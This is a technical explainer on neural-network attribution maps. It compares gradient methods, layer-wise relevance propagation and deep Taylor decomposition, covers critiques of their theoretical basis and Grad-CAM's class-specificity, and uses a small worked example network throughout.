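# Combining gradients and relevance propagation in attribution maps for deep networks

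## What is an attribution map, and what signals is it built from?

An attribution map gives each part of a neural network's input a number that measures how much that part contributed to a chosen output. For an image classifier, the parts are pixels or small square patches, and the map usually appears as a heatmap over the picture. For a language model, they are tokens, the words and word fragments that the model reads. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, formally define an attribution as a value $R_i^c$, the contribution of input feature $x_i$ to a chosen output neuron $c$. Features that raise the output have positive values, shown by convention in red, and features that lower it have negative values, shown in blue.

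Attribution maps were originally used to check models. A classifier can score well on a benchmark by exploiting an artefact in the data, and a human expert can't detect this from its output ("cat") alone. Attributions are now also used to change models. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) lists recent work that uses them to correct spurious behaviour in vision models, to find the parts of a language model that retrieve information, and to steer generated text toward instructions or evidence. A bad map can therefore spoil a procedure that relies on it, as well as mislead the person looking at it.

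### The network and its two passes

A network consists of neurons arranged in layers, from the input at the bottom to the output at the top. Each neuron multiplies the activations (output values) of neurons in the layer below by learned weights, adds the results together, usually with a constant called a bias, and applies a simple nonlinear function to the total. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. Shallow layers are near the input pixels, and deep layers are near the output. The top layer of a classifier produces one raw score per class, called a logit, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities.

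The forward pass takes an input through the layers to the logits. A backward pass starts at one logit and propagates a quantity back, layer by layer, to the input. Gradient methods and relevance propagation both work this way, but they propagate different quantities.

Attribution methods generally start from a class's logit rather than its probability. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) gave the reason in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, where they generated synthetic images that maximise a class's score. A class's probability can rise simply because the other classes' scores fall. Likewise, an attribution map that started from the probability would show a pixel that only counts against "cat" as evidence for "dog".

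A very small network is enough to follow the arithmetic. It has two inputs, two hidden neurons, two classes and no biases:

$$h_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2),\qquad h_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1-x_2),\qquad A=2h_1+h_2,\qquad B=2h_1-h_2.$$

For the input $x=(2,1)$, both hidden neurons equal 3. Class A then has a logit of 9 and class B a logit of 3, so the network predicts A.

### Gradients

The gradient of a logit with respect to an input is the rate at which the logit changes when that input changes slightly. The chain rule computes it by multiplying the weights along each path from the input to the logit and adding up the products, leaving out any path through a ReLU that is currently at zero. Two paths lead from $x_1$ to A. The one through $h_1$ contributes $1\times 2$ and the one through $h_2$ contributes $2\times 1$, so the gradient is 4. The paths from $x_2$ to A contribute $1\times 2$ and $-1\times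 1$, so the gradient is 1. For class B, the two paths from $x_1$ cancel ($2-2=0$), and those from $x_2$ add up to 3.

Simonyan and colleagues turned this into a picture by taking the gradient's magnitude at each pixel, or the largest magnitude among the colour channels. This requires a single backward pass. The bright pixels are those where a small change affects the score most. The picture therefore measures sensitivity, which is a slightly odd thing to want from an explanation. Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017) note in *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* that sensitivity shows what would make the image more or less a car, when the more basic question is what makes it a car.

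In an example from Ancona and colleagues, your capital in ten years will be $1.05x_1+10x_2$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the amounts you put into two investments. The gradients are 1.05 and 10, so the next dollar should go into the second investment. But if you put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, you will have $115,000, of which $105,000 came from the first. To explain this total, you multiply each gradient by the amount invested.

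That product is gradient × input:

$$R_i^c = x_i\,\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_i},$$

where $S_c$ is the logit of class $c$. In the small network it gives $(2\times 4,\ 1\times 1)=(8,1)$ for class A and $(0,3)$ for class B. The first pair adds up to 9 and the second to 3, which are the two logits. Montavon and colleagues show that this always happens in a ReLU network without biases. Multiplying the input of such a network by any positive number multiplies its output by the same number, so around a given input the function behaves like a plain weighted sum with nothing left over. (The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* by Sarpong and Commey (2026) lists the property as holding only for linear models. That is too strict, since the small network is not linear and has it.) Once a network has biases, the sum misses whatever part of the score the biases supply.

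Gradient × input is still a local measure, computed with every ReLU fixed in its current on or off state. It assigns $x_1$ zero attribution for class B, even though setting $x_1$ to zero switches off $h_2$ and lowers B's logit from 3 to 2.

### Relevance

Relevance propagation carries the score itself. It treats the logit as an amount to share out: divide it among the neurons of the layer below, divide each neuron's share among the neurons below that, and continue to the input. The share that ends up at a neuron or a pixel is its relevance. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, named the approach, and the abbreviation LRP has stuck. Its defining requirement is conservation. If $R_j^{(l)}$ is the relevance of neuron $j$ in layer $l$, and $f(x)$ is the logit under explanation, then

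$$\sum_i R_i^{(\text{input})}=\cdots=\sum_j R_j^{(l)}=\sum_k R_k^{(l+1)}=\cdots=f(x).$$

Montavon and colleagues compare this to an electrical circuit, where the current entering each junction must equal the current leaving it, so the same total flows in at one end and out at the other.

In the first step for class A, $h_1$ supplies 6 of the logit of 9 and $h_2$ supplies 3, so these are their relevances. Class B is harder because $h_1$ supplies 6 and $h_2$ supplies −3. You could keep both numbers, which still total 3, or ignore the negative contribution and assign all 3 to $h_1$. Both choices satisfy conservation, but they lead to very different maps.

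Conservation fixes the total relevance but not how it is divided among the inputs. Bach and colleagues explicitly define LRP as a set of constraints that many algorithms can satisfy. One rule they give as an example conserves relevance but assigns every input the same sign as the prediction, so every pixel in a picture of a cat would count as evidence for the cat. They considered this unrealistic for many classification problems.

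The two families also overlap. Ancona and colleagues proved that one standard LRP rule, which keeps positive and negative contributions together, gives exactly the same result as gradient × input when all the nonlinearities are ReLUs. When people contrast "gradients" with "relevance" in image classifiers, they usually use "relevance" to mean the LRP rules that keep only the positive contributions. Both approaches remain in use beyond images. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) tests input × gradient and several LRP variants, among other methods, on language models.

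### What a map is supposed to show

If a network recognises a dog almost entirely from its ears and muzzle, an attribution map could highlight only those parts or the whole dog. *Visualization of Supervised and Self-Supervised Neural Networks via Attribution Guided Factorization* (Gur, Ali and Wolf, 2021) distinguishes the pixels that affect the classification most from the pixels the network identifies as belonging to the class, and its method is meant to show the latter. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (Chefer, Gur and Wolf, 2020) notes that the field has not agreed on what a map should highlight. A map of the whole object looks better to people and is more useful for later processing, but the decisive evidence may be in a few sparse spots.

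Simonyan and colleagues wanted to use gradient maps to locate objects, but expected the maps to highlight only the most distinctive part of each one. They took the most salient 5% of pixels as a sample of the object and the least salient 30% as a sample of the background, then used a colour-based segmentation algorithm to fill in the rest. This gave a 46.4% error rate in the 2013 ImageNet localisation challenge, against 29.9% for the winner, which was trained on object locations. The result is respectable for a network trained only on image labels, but it needed the segmentation step to get from the pixels that mattered to the classification to the location of the object.

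This ambiguity probably causes some of the disagreement between attribution methods. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

You also have to choose which class to explain. If a picture contains a dog and a cat, you can start the backward pass from either class's logit. A class-specific method then gives two different maps, while a class-insensitive method gives nearly the same map for both.

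### The two standard tests

Perturbation tests address the first question, which pixels affect the classification. In the version that Chefer and colleagues use, the experimenter ranks the pixels of each image by the map, masks more and more of them, and records the network's accuracy at each step. The area under the curve (AUC) of accuracy against the fraction of pixels removed, here from 10% to 90%, summarises the results in one number.

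- The positive perturbation test removes the most relevant pixels first. Accuracy should collapse quickly if the map is good, so a lower AUC is better.
- The negative perturbation test removes the least relevant pixels first. Accuracy should hold up, so a higher AUC is better.

These are easy to mix up when reading results tables. Montavon and colleagues describe pixel-flipping, which is similar to the positive test but tracks the class score instead of accuracy. A low AUC is good in that test too.

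We can run both tests on the small network by setting removed inputs to zero and tracking A's logit. Gradient × input ranks $x_1$ first, with a score of 8 against 1 for $x_2$. The positive test removes $x_1$ and then $x_2$, which takes the logit from 9 to 2 to 0. The negative test uses the opposite order, which takes it from 9 to 8 to 0. If we join the points with straight lines and count the whole removal as a width of 1, the area under the curve is 3.25 for the positive test and 6.25 for the negative test. The positive area is low and the negative area is high, as expected for a sensible ranking.

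Either test can use maps for the class the network predicted or maps for the true class, often called the target class. A class-specific method can do better with true-class maps, while a class-insensitive method scores about the same with both, so comparing the two results is also a rough check on class-specificity.

Segmentation tests address the second question, which pixels belong to the class, by comparing the map with a hand-drawn outline of the object. Chefer and colleagues use 4,276 annotated ImageNet images and three measures, for which higher is better. Pixel accuracy is the share of pixels that the map places on the correct side of the outline after it is thresholded at its mean value. Mean intersection-over-union (mIoU) divides the overlap between map and object by the area they cover together. Mean average precision (mAP) uses the map's graded values, so it needs no threshold.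 Both kinds of test have limitations. A half-masked image is unlike anything the network saw in training, and an outline shows where the object is even if the network used other pixels.

### Class at the top, detail at the bottom

Gur and colleagues gave VGG-19, a convolutional image classifier, pictures with two clearly visible objects and produced a map for each object. Grad-CAM, which uses gradients at a deep layer to build a coarse class map, highlighted the requested object as a blurry region. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) traced fine edges at the pixel level, but roughly the same ones for both classes. FullGrad, a gradient method that does reach the input, also gave similar maps for both, so extending gradients to the input is not enough to tell the classes apart.

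The negative perturbation test shows the same pattern. LRP had an AUC of 26.8 for both the predicted and target classes, while Grad-CAM's rose from 37.8 for the predicted class to 39.4 for the target class. Grad-CAM had little room to improve because the predicted class is already the true class for most images. Chefer and colleagues found the same pattern on a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches. Of the existing methods they compared on two-object images, only Grad-CAM produced different maps for the two classes. This contrast is a tendency with exceptions, and *EVO-LRP* (2025) states only that standard LRP "may exhibit" class-agnostic behaviour.

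In the small network, gradient × input separates the classes well at the input, giving $(8,1)$ for A and $(0,3)$ for B. The network therefore does not show the gradient half of the problem, which occurs at the pixels of a real classifier and requires more layers.

Gradients and relevance may work well together because each seems to provide what the other lacks. Gradients at a deep layer indicate which region supports the class, and relevance can carry a score down to individual pixels. Using gradients to direct relevance might produce a map that is both sharp and class-specific. Gur and colleagues try this by accumulating both signals layer by layer through a convolutional network. Chefer and colleagues try it by multiplying the signals inside the layers where a transformer mixes information between patches.

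*Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026) reviews several methods, including LayerCAM, a simpler alternative that gets sharper maps without relevance propagation. LayerCAM fuses Grad-CAM-style maps from several layers, combining the fine detail in shallow layers with the class evidence in deep ones. A hybrid of gradients and relevance propagation therefore has to outperform LayerCAM as well as either signal alone.

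## How does deep Taylor decomposition justify relevance propagation?

Conservation doesn't determine how to split relevance between neurons, so every version of LRP needs a rule for this. Bach and colleagues proposed several rules, and people chose among them mostly by trial and error, keeping the settings whose maps looked good. Deep Taylor decomposition (DTD) was an attempt to derive the rules from the Taylor expansion, which approximates a function by its value and slope at a nearby point.

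### The rules

Let $a_i$ be the activation of neuron $i$, $w_{ij}$ the weight that connects it to neuron $j$ in the layer above, and $b_j$ the bias of $j$. The contribution of $i$ to $j$ is $z_{ij}=a_iw_{ij}$. The backward pass divides the relevance $R_j$ of neuron $j$ among the neurons in the layer below. The relevance of each lower neuron is the sum of the fractions it receives from all the neurons above it.

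The LRP-0 rule makes each fraction proportional to the contribution, whatever its sign:

$$R_i=\sum_j\frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'}z_{i'j}}\,R_j .$$

This can go badly wrong when positive and negative contributions nearly cancel. If a neuron has contributions of 100 and −99 and a relevance of 1, it passes down 100 and −99. The epsilon rule limits the damage by adding a small constant to the denominator, with the same sign as the total:

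$$R_i=\sum_j\frac{z_{ij}}{t_j+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(t_j)}\,R_j,\qquad t_j=\sum_{i'}z_{i'j}+b_j .$$

With $\varepsilon=1$, the same neuron passes down 50 and −49.5. The numbers are smaller, but they now add up to 0.5, so half of the relevance has disappeared.

The alpha-beta rule handles the two signs separately. Write $z_{ij}^+$ for a contribution if it is positive (and zero otherwise), and $z_{ij}^-$ for a contribution if it is negative. Leaving out biases,

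$$R_i=\sum_j\left(\alpha\,\frac{z_{ij}^+}{\sum_{i'}z_{i'j}^+}-\beta\,\frac{z_{ij}^-}{\sum_{i'}z_{i'j}^-}\right)R_j,\qquad \alpha-\beta=1 .$$

Larger values of $\beta$ put more negative relevance into the map. Setting $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0$ removes negative relevance altogether. The result is the z+ rule, which divides each neuron's relevance in proportion to its positive contributions alone. If $P_j$ is the total of the positive contributions to neuron $j$, then

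$$R_i=\sum_j R_j\,\frac{z_{ij}^+}{P_j},\qquad P_j=\sum_{i'}z_{i'j}^+ .$$

Class A of the small network has a logit of 9. Both hidden neurons contribute positively to it, so LRP-0 and z+ give the same hidden relevances, $(6,3)$. The inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ contribute 2 and 1 to $h_1$, so both rules split its relevance of 6 into 4 for $x_1$ and 2 for $x_2$.

LRP-0 and the z+ rule differ at $h_2$, which receives 4 from $x_1$ and −1 from $x_2$. LRP-0 splits its relevance of 3 into 4 and −1, while the z+ rule gives all 3 to $x_1$. (The alpha-beta rule with $\alpha=2$ and $\beta=1$ would give 6 and −3.) The shares add up to an input relevance of $(8,1)$ under LRP-0 and $(7,2)$ under z+, both totaling 9. The z+ rule assigns more to $x_2$ because it ignores $x_2$'s negative contribution to $h_2$.

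### Why LRP-0 is gradient × input

The LRP-0 result, $(8,1)$, is the same as the gradient × input result for class A. To see why this happens in any ReLU network without biases, divide each active neuron's relevance by its activation and call the result $c_j=R_j/a_j$. An active neuron's activation is exactly the sum of its contributions, so the denominator in LRP-0 is just $a_j$. The rule becomes

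$$R_i=\sum_{j\ \text{active}}a_iw_{ij}\frac{R_j}{a_j}=a_i\sum_{j\ \text{active}}w_{ij}c_j,\qquad\text{so}\qquad c_i=\sum_{j\ \text{active}}w_{ij}c_j .$$

The last equation has the same form as the chain rule, which gives the gradient of the logit with respect to $a_i$ as a sum over the active neurons above of the weight times the gradient one layer up. Both recursions start from 1 at the logit, since the logit's relevance is the logit itself. So $c_i$ is the gradient at every layer, and relevance is activation times gradient down to the input. In the small network, $c$ is $6/3=2$ for $h_1$ and $3/3=1$ for $h_2$. One layer down, it is 4 for $x_1$ and 1 for $x_2$, the same as the gradients of A.

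Ancona and colleagues proved this equivalence, but *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition* (Sixt and Landgraf, 2022) credits a 2016 paper by Avanti Shrikumar and colleagues with noticing it first. LRP can offer more than gradients in such a network only if it uses a different rule, and that rule needs its own justification.

### Expanding the whole network

In *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* (2015, published as a journal article in 2017), Montavon, Bach and colleagues set out to justify relevance propagation. They begin with a score $f(x)$ that is never negative and is zero when the object is absent. They ask for a map that is conservative, as in LRP, and also positive, meaning that no value is below zero. Requiring positive maps amounts to assuming that no pixel can count against the object. They call a map "consistent" if it meets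 both conditions. This is a fairly weak requirement, since spreading the score evenly over all the pixels satisfies it, and so does giving all of it to the first pixel.

Something else has to select the map, and this is where the Taylor expansion comes in. Choose a root point $\tilde x$, an input for which the score is zero. To first order,

$$f(x)=\underbrace{f(\tilde x)}_{0}+\sum_p\underbrace{\left.\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_p}\right|_{\tilde x}(x_p-\tilde x_p)}_{R_p}+\text{higher-order terms}.$$

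Each term of the sum is the relevance of one pixel $p$. Montavon and colleagues illustrate this with a photograph of a building. The root is the same photograph with the building blurred out, so subtracting it from the original leaves only the building. Multiplying that difference by the gradient shows which parts of the building raise the score.

A good root removes the object and changes as little else as possible, so the natural choice is the root nearest to $x$. In the small network, the origin is the nearest input where A's logit is zero. The gradient on the side of the origin facing $x$ is $(4,1)$, and multiplying it by the difference $(2,1)$ gives $(8,1)$ again.

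For a real classifier, you have to search for the root step by step, running the network each time. This is slow, and because the problem is not convex, the search may never find the nearest root. The higher-order terms also account for some of the score, and there is no obvious way to divide them among pixels because they involve several pixels at once. Sixt and Landgraf list two further problems identified by DTD's developers. Changes too small for a person to see can sometimes change a network's output completely, so the nearest root may differ from the image by something that looks like noise. The gradient of a deep network is also noisy, even where the network's output is accurate.

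### One neuron at a time

DTD replaces this hard expansion with many easier ones, one for each neuron. It treats a neuron's relevance as a function of the activations in the layer directly below, then expands that function around its own root to redistribute the relevance to that layer.

The simplest case is a network whose output adds up the activations of one layer of ReLU neurons. The output's relevance is its own value, and each neuron's relevance is its activation:

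$$R_j=\max\Big(0,\ \sum_i a_iw_{ij}+b_j\Big),\qquad b_j\le 0 .$$

Montavon and colleagues require the bias to be zero or negative so that the neuron is off when its inputs are all zero. To find a root for an active neuron, start at the actual activations $a$ and move in a straight line against some direction $v$ until the neuron reaches zero. The stopping point is

$$\tilde a=a-t\,v,\qquad t=\frac{R_j}{\sum_{i'}w_{i'j}v_{i'}} .$$

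The slope along the way is just the weight, so the share of input $i$ is $w_{ij}(a_i-\tilde a_i)$, or

$$R_{i\leftarrow j}=\frac{w_{ij}v_i}{\sum_{i'}w_{i'j}v_{i'}}\,R_j .$$

The remaining choice is $v$. ReLU activations can't be negative, so a sensible root shouldn't contain negative values either. DTD shrinks only the activations that have positive weights, all by the same proportion, and leaves the others unchanged. The neuron must reach zero somewhere along this line, because only negative contributions and a non-positive bias remain at its far end. This means setting $v_i=a_i$ where the weight is positive and $v_i=0$ elsewhere, which turns the formula into the z+ rule. *Deep Taylor Decomposition of Neural Networks*, a shorter treatment, applies the rule to any ReLU neuron with positive inputs and a negative bias.

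The derivation lets us interpret the z+ rule as comparing the neuron's actual inputs with a second set, in which the inputs that raise its activation are reduced. Inputs that lower its activation are the same in both sets, so they get no relevance.

The first layer of a network needs different treatment because pixel values can be negative after preprocessing. If the inputs can be any real numbers, Montavon and colleagues take the nearest root in straight-line distance. The direction $v$ is then the weight vector itself, which leads to the w² rule:

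$$R_i=\sum_j R_j\,\frac{w_{ij}^2}{\lVert w_j\rVert^2},$$

where $\lVert w_j\rVert^2$ is the total of the squared weights into neuron $j$.

Pixels, though, usually have a lowest value $l_i\le 0$ and a highest value $h_i\ge 0$. For these they search toward the picture that would suit the neuron least, with every positively weighted pixel at its lowest value and every negatively weighted pixel at its highest. This gives the bounded-pixel rule, written $z^{\mathcal B}$:

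$$R_i=\sum_j\frac{z_{ij}-l_iw_{ij}^+-h_iw_{ij}^-}{\sum_{i'}\big(z_{i'j}-l_{i'}w_{i'j}^+-h_{i'}w_{i'j}^-\big)}\,R_j,$$

where $w_{ij}^+$ and $w_{ij}^-$ are the positive and negative parts of the weight.

All four choices are easy to compare on $h_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1-x_2)$, which has a relevance of 3 for class A at the input $(2,1)$. For the bounded-pixel rule, suppose the inputs range from −1 to 3.

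| Rule | Direction $v$ | Root point | Relevance passed to $(x_1,x_2)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | $(2,1)$ | $(0,0)$ | $(4,-1)$ |
| z+ | $(2,0)$ | $(0.5,1)$ | $(3,0)$ |
| w² | $(2,-1)$ | $(0.8,1.6)$ | $(2.4,0.6)$ |
| $z^{\mathcal B}$ | $(3,-2)$ | $(0.875,1.75)$ | $(2.25,0.75)$ |

Each root makes $2x_1-x_2$ equal to zero, and each pair of shares adds up to 3. LRP-0 also fits the scheme, with the origin as its root, but it fails the positivity condition. The last two rows give $x_2$ positive relevance although its contribution to $h_2$ is negative. This is because $x_2$ is higher at the root than its actual value of 1, so the rule counts its low value as contributing to the neuron's activation. A dark pixel can receive relevance in the same way if the neuron responds to darkness.

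### Through many layers

So far each neuron's relevance has been a simple ReLU function of its inputs. In the middle of a deep network this is no longer true, because the relevance has come down through several layers and depends on everything that happened above. Montavon and colleagues deal with this by looking at what the z+ rule produces. If the layer above, with neurons $l$, used that rule, then the relevance of neuron $k$ is

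$$R_k=a_k\cdot c_k,\qquad c_k=\sum_l\frac{w_{kl}^+R_l}{\sum_{k'}a_{k'}w_{k'l}^+} .$$

The factor $c_k$ carries the information from the layers above. It also depends on the activations in $k$'s own layer, and therefore on the layers below, but deep Taylor decomposition treats it as a constant on the argument that this dependence is weak. The relevance is then a ReLU neuron multiplied by a constant. The constant cancels from the fractions, so the one-layer rules apply unchanged, and the argument can be repeated for the next layer down.

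This training-free relevance model requires the z+ rule in every layer except the first, which can use the w² or bounded-pixel rule instead. The alternative is to train a small extra model to predict each neuron's relevance from the activations below it, which is a lot of work for a large network.

In the small network, $c_k$ is exactly constant for class A while both hidden neurons stay active, with values of 2 and 1. For class B, it varies with the input. At $(2,1)$, the z+ rule assigns the whole logit of 3 to $h_1$, whose activation is 3, so the factor is 1. At $(1,1)$, the logit is still 3, but $h_1$ falls to 2 and the factor rises to 1.5. Whether this large change matters depends on how far the root lies from the input.

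### The 2015 experiments

Montavon and colleagues first tried the method on handwritten digits from MNIST. They put two digits side by side and trained a network with one hidden layer of 400 neurons to output 100 if one of the digits was between 0 and 3, and zero otherwise. The other digit, between 4 and 9, was a distraction. Every method they compared put most of the relevance on the correct digit. Squared gradients gave patchy maps and put a lot of relevance on the empty border. Expanding the whole function at its nearest root lost a large fraction of the score. DTD with the bounded-pixel rule covered the entire digit and conserved the score, but its maps were blurry. In a network with two hidden layers, the training-free model did about as well as the trained one.

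They then applied the training-free version to two ImageNet classifiers, CaffeNet and GoogLeNet, without retraining either. The maps highlighted a shark's dorsal fin, a cat's head, the flame above some matches and the wheels of a motorbike. The maps worked less well for sheep against a background of the same colour, where much of the relevance fell on the surroundings.

This evidence is thin by later standards. The MNIST measurements check that the maps are conservative and positive, which the mathematics already guarantees for these rules, and the ImageNet evidence comes from looking at a handful of pictures. The comparison with the older LRP rules was mixed. DTD gave similar-looking maps on every network without tuning, while the best alpha-beta setting for LRP varied by network. Setting $\alpha=2$ and $\beta=1$ worked well on CaffeNet but gave maps that were too sparse on GoogLeNet. But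 the LRP maps were sharper and put less relevance on irrelevant parts of the image, which Montavon and colleagues left for future work to explain.

### Sixt and Landgraf's critique

The theory later did more than the experiments to support trust in LRP. Sixt and Landgraf quote a 2022 overview, co-written by one of LRP's inventors, that lists LRP's "theoretical underpinning" as one reason to trust it. They had reason to doubt that the theory was sound. *When Explanations Lie*, an earlier paper by Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, had found that maps from DTD and several related methods did not depend on the parameters of a network's later layers, and so hardly changed with the class being explained.

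Their critique starts from the fact that a ReLU network is piecewise linear. The gradient stays the same as long as no ReLU switches on or off, and the linear region of $x$ is the set of inputs you can reach from $x$ without changing the gradient. A first-order Taylor expansion is exact if the root is in this region. If the root is outside, the gradient there may be unrelated to the gradient at $x$, and the error is unbounded. Linear regions can be tiny, since in the worst case their number grows exponentially with depth.

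Sixt and Landgraf proved that expanding neuron by neuron doesn't avoid this problem, even though a single neuron has only one kink. The relevance being expanded depends on all the layers above, so a valid root at any layer must lie within the linear region of the network from that layer to the output. The origin isn't a safe choice of root either, even if biases are restricted to non-positive values. If every bias in a layer is −1, all its neurons are off at the origin, and the gradient there is zero.

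They then looked at what happens when you carry out the recursion exactly. Moving down a layer means differentiating the relevance you have just computed, and that relevance contains a root. With a single input $a$, a slope $g$ and a root $\tilde a(a)$ that may depend on the input,

$$R(a)=g\,\big(a-\tilde a(a)\big),\qquad \frac{dR}{da}=g\,\big(1-\tilde a'(a)\big).$$

Suppose that the root stays where it is when the input moves slightly. Then $\tilde a'=0$, the derivative is the ordinary slope $g$, and the slopes from successive layers multiply together just as they do in the chain rule. For a full network Sixt and Landgraf obtained

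$$R(x)=R(\tilde x)+\nabla f(x)\odot(x-\tilde x),$$

where $\odot$ means multiplying element by element. With $\tilde x=0$ and $R(0)=0$, this is gradient × input. Keeping one root for each linear region is a perfectly reasonable choice, and even an efficient one, but it leads straight back to the noisy gradient that DTD was meant to improve on.

If the root moves with the input, the factor $1-\tilde a'$ can take any value. A root that moves at the same rate as the input reduces the relevance below it to zero, and one that moves at the same rate in the opposite direction doubles it. With many inputs, the root's derivatives can also shift relevance from one input to another. DTD gives guidance on where a root should be but not on how it should move, so in principle a suitable choice of roots can justify any map. The root that the z+ rule uses for $h_2$, $(x_2/2,\ x_2)$, moves with the input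 because it depends on $x_2$.

This second result applies to the exact recursion, which few people would want to run. The training-free version treats the factor $c_k$ as constant, so it never differentiates the root. However, $c_k$ can be close to constant only near the input, and nothing in the method keeps the roots there.

Sixt and Landgraf tested how often the roots fall outside the input's linear region. They built a network with three layers of ten neurons each, gave it random weights and non-positive biases, and computed the roots for 1,000 random inputs. They counted a root as being in the input's region if the two points had equal gradients, which can include roots from other regions, since separate regions can share a gradient. None of the four rules they tried produced roots that always met this criterion. One was the gamma rule, a compromise between LRP-0 and z+ that gives positive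 contributions extra weight. With its parameter set to 1, only 38.70% of the roots had the same gradient as the input. For 13.85% of the roots, the network's output was the same as for the original input, so the difference between the two points can't explain that output.

The network was untrained, so these percentages don't show how often roots fall outside the input's linear region in a trained classifier. Sixt and Landgraf wanted only a counterexample, which is enough to refute a general guarantee. They expect roots to fall outside more often in deeper networks, because those have more regions. Replacing the ReLU with a smooth function would remove the kinks, but each layer would then add an order of derivative to the expansion, so a network of $n$ layers would need derivatives of order $n$.

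The critique removes DTD as a reason for preferring one rule to another, but it doesn't prove that z+ maps are bad, since a rule can be useful without a derivation. DTD's developers seem to have moved some way in this direction. Sixt and Landgraf point to a 2019 overview in which Montavon and others recommend mixing LRP-0, epsilon and gamma rules, inspecting the network's layers, and asking the user which kind of explanation is easiest to understand. This may be good advice, but it doesn't justify the rules mathematically. In a later thesis, Sixt (2024) again concluded that DTD either leaves the map undetermined or reduces to gradient × input.

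### A test with known answers

The best case for the z+ rule was empirical. Leila Arras, Ahmed Osman and Wojciech Samek, the last of whom helped develop both LRP and DTD, tested attribution methods on questions about computer-generated scenes of simple objects, so they knew which object each question was about. The z+ rule highlighted that object particularly well. This was also an answer to the earlier finding that such maps ignore the later layers. Arras, Osman and Samek suggested that the problem might become serious only in networks with a very large number of layers.

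Sixt and Landgraf repeated the experiment with a network of the same type, which answered 93.47% of questions correctly, against 93.3% for the original. In 1,000 cases, they then compared the map for the correct answer with the map for a wrong answer of the same kind, such as "cube" instead of "sphere", which the original study had not done. The maps looked the same. When they changed the question instead, the maps changed considerably, and about ten times as many pixels showed a near-maximal difference.

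This network divides the image into an 8-by-8 grid, forms every pair of cells, and attaches an encoding of the question to each pair. The question therefore affects the activations during the forward pass, and cells that match it respond more strongly. Relevance flows back toward strong activations whichever answer you start from, so it reaches the right object even when you start from the wrong answer. Comparing the relevance with the known object can't detect this, because the object is the same for both answers.

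## Why do gradients separate classes at deep layers but not at the pixels?

Most layers of an image classifier such as VGG-19 are convolutional. A convolutional layer slides small filters over the layer below, and each filter produces a channel, a grid of activations that records how strongly one pattern appears at each position. From shallow to deep layers, the grids become coarser and the patterns change from simple ones such as edges to ones closer to object parts. How well gradients separate classes depends heavily on which layer's grids you use.

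### How Grad-CAM builds a map

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, use the deepest convolutional layer. Let $A^k_{ij}$ be the activation of channel $k$ at position $(i,j)$, and let $Z$ be the number of positions. The first step averages the gradient of the logit $S_c$ over all positions, which gives each channel a single weight:

$$\alpha_k^c=\frac1Z\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}.$$

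The second step multiplies each channel by its weight, adds the channels together and sets negative totals to zero:

$$L^c=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k\alpha_k^cA^k\Big).$$

Interpolation then enlarges this small map to the size of the image.

Suppose a layer has two positions, with a cat on the left and a dog on the right. One channel responds to cat faces, with activations $(4,0)$, and another to dog muzzles, with activations $(0,5)$. If the average gradients of the "cat" logit for these channels are 2 and −1, the weighted sum is $(8,-5)$, and setting negative values to zero gives the map $(8,0)$. If the average gradients of the "dog" logit are −1 and 2, the map is $(0,10)$. The activations are the same in both cases, so the weights alone separate the classes.

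When Selvaraju and colleagues left out the step that sets negative totals to zero, the error in locating ImageNet objects rose from 59.65% to 74.98%.

### Why this works near the output

Some networks average each channel of the last convolutional layer over space and pass the averages straight to a linear layer. Apart from a bias, the logit is then

$$S_c=\sum_k w_k^c\,\frac1Z\sum_{i,j}A^k_{ij}.$$

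The gradient is $w_k^c/Z$ at every position, so averaging it loses nothing. Before the final ReLU, the map's values sum to exactly this logit. An older method, class activation mapping (CAM), works only for networks of this kind, and Grad-CAM extends it to others. VGG-16 has fully connected layers with ReLUs above its last convolutional layer, so Grad-CAM's weights are a linear approximation there. The approximation is fairly good because few nonlinear steps remain, and the channels already respond to parts that belong to particular classes.

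Maps computed at a deep layer have low resolution. The last convolutional layer of VGG-16 has a 14-by-14 grid, so for an image 224 pixels wide, each cell stands for a block of 16 by 16 pixels. Selvaraju and colleagues found that thin objects such as bicycles could go missing. Enlarging the map also assumes that each cell corresponds to the same place in the image. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) calls this "a huge leap of trust", but accepts it as roughly right because convolutional layers preserve location.

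The maps are nevertheless good at finding objects. On VGG-16, drawing a box around the largest bright region gave a localisation error of 56.51%, compared with 61.12% for the input gradients of Simonyan and colleagues. Selvaraju and colleagues altered a picture of a cat and a dog until the network gave "airliner" a probability above 0.9999, and Grad-CAM could still locate both animals. This suggests that Grad-CAM is class-specific, but it also means a clear map for "cat" doesn't imply a high probability for "cat".

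### What changes in shallower layers

An edge channel responds to cats, dogs and furniture alike, so no single weight can make it pick out the cat. The gradient might still differ between positions, but averaging over them removes that information. Suppose the channel has an activation of 3 on both a cat's ear and a fence. A stronger edge at the ear would raise the "cat" logit (a gradient of 2), while one at the fence would lower it (a gradient of −2). The average is zero, so the channel contributes nothing to the map. If the gradients are 2 and −1 instead, the average is 0.5, and the ear and the fence both score 1.5.

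Selvaraju and colleagues tried Grad-CAM on different layers of two image classifiers, VGG-16 and AlexNet. The maps for "tiger cat" got steadily worse at layers closer to the input.

At the pixels there are no pattern channels left to weight, only colours, so the map has to come from the gradient at each pixel. The chain rule suggests why this looks similar for different classes. If $h_k$ are the neurons of a deep layer,

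$$\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_p}=\sum_k\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial h_k}\,\frac{\partial h_k}{\partial x_p}.$$

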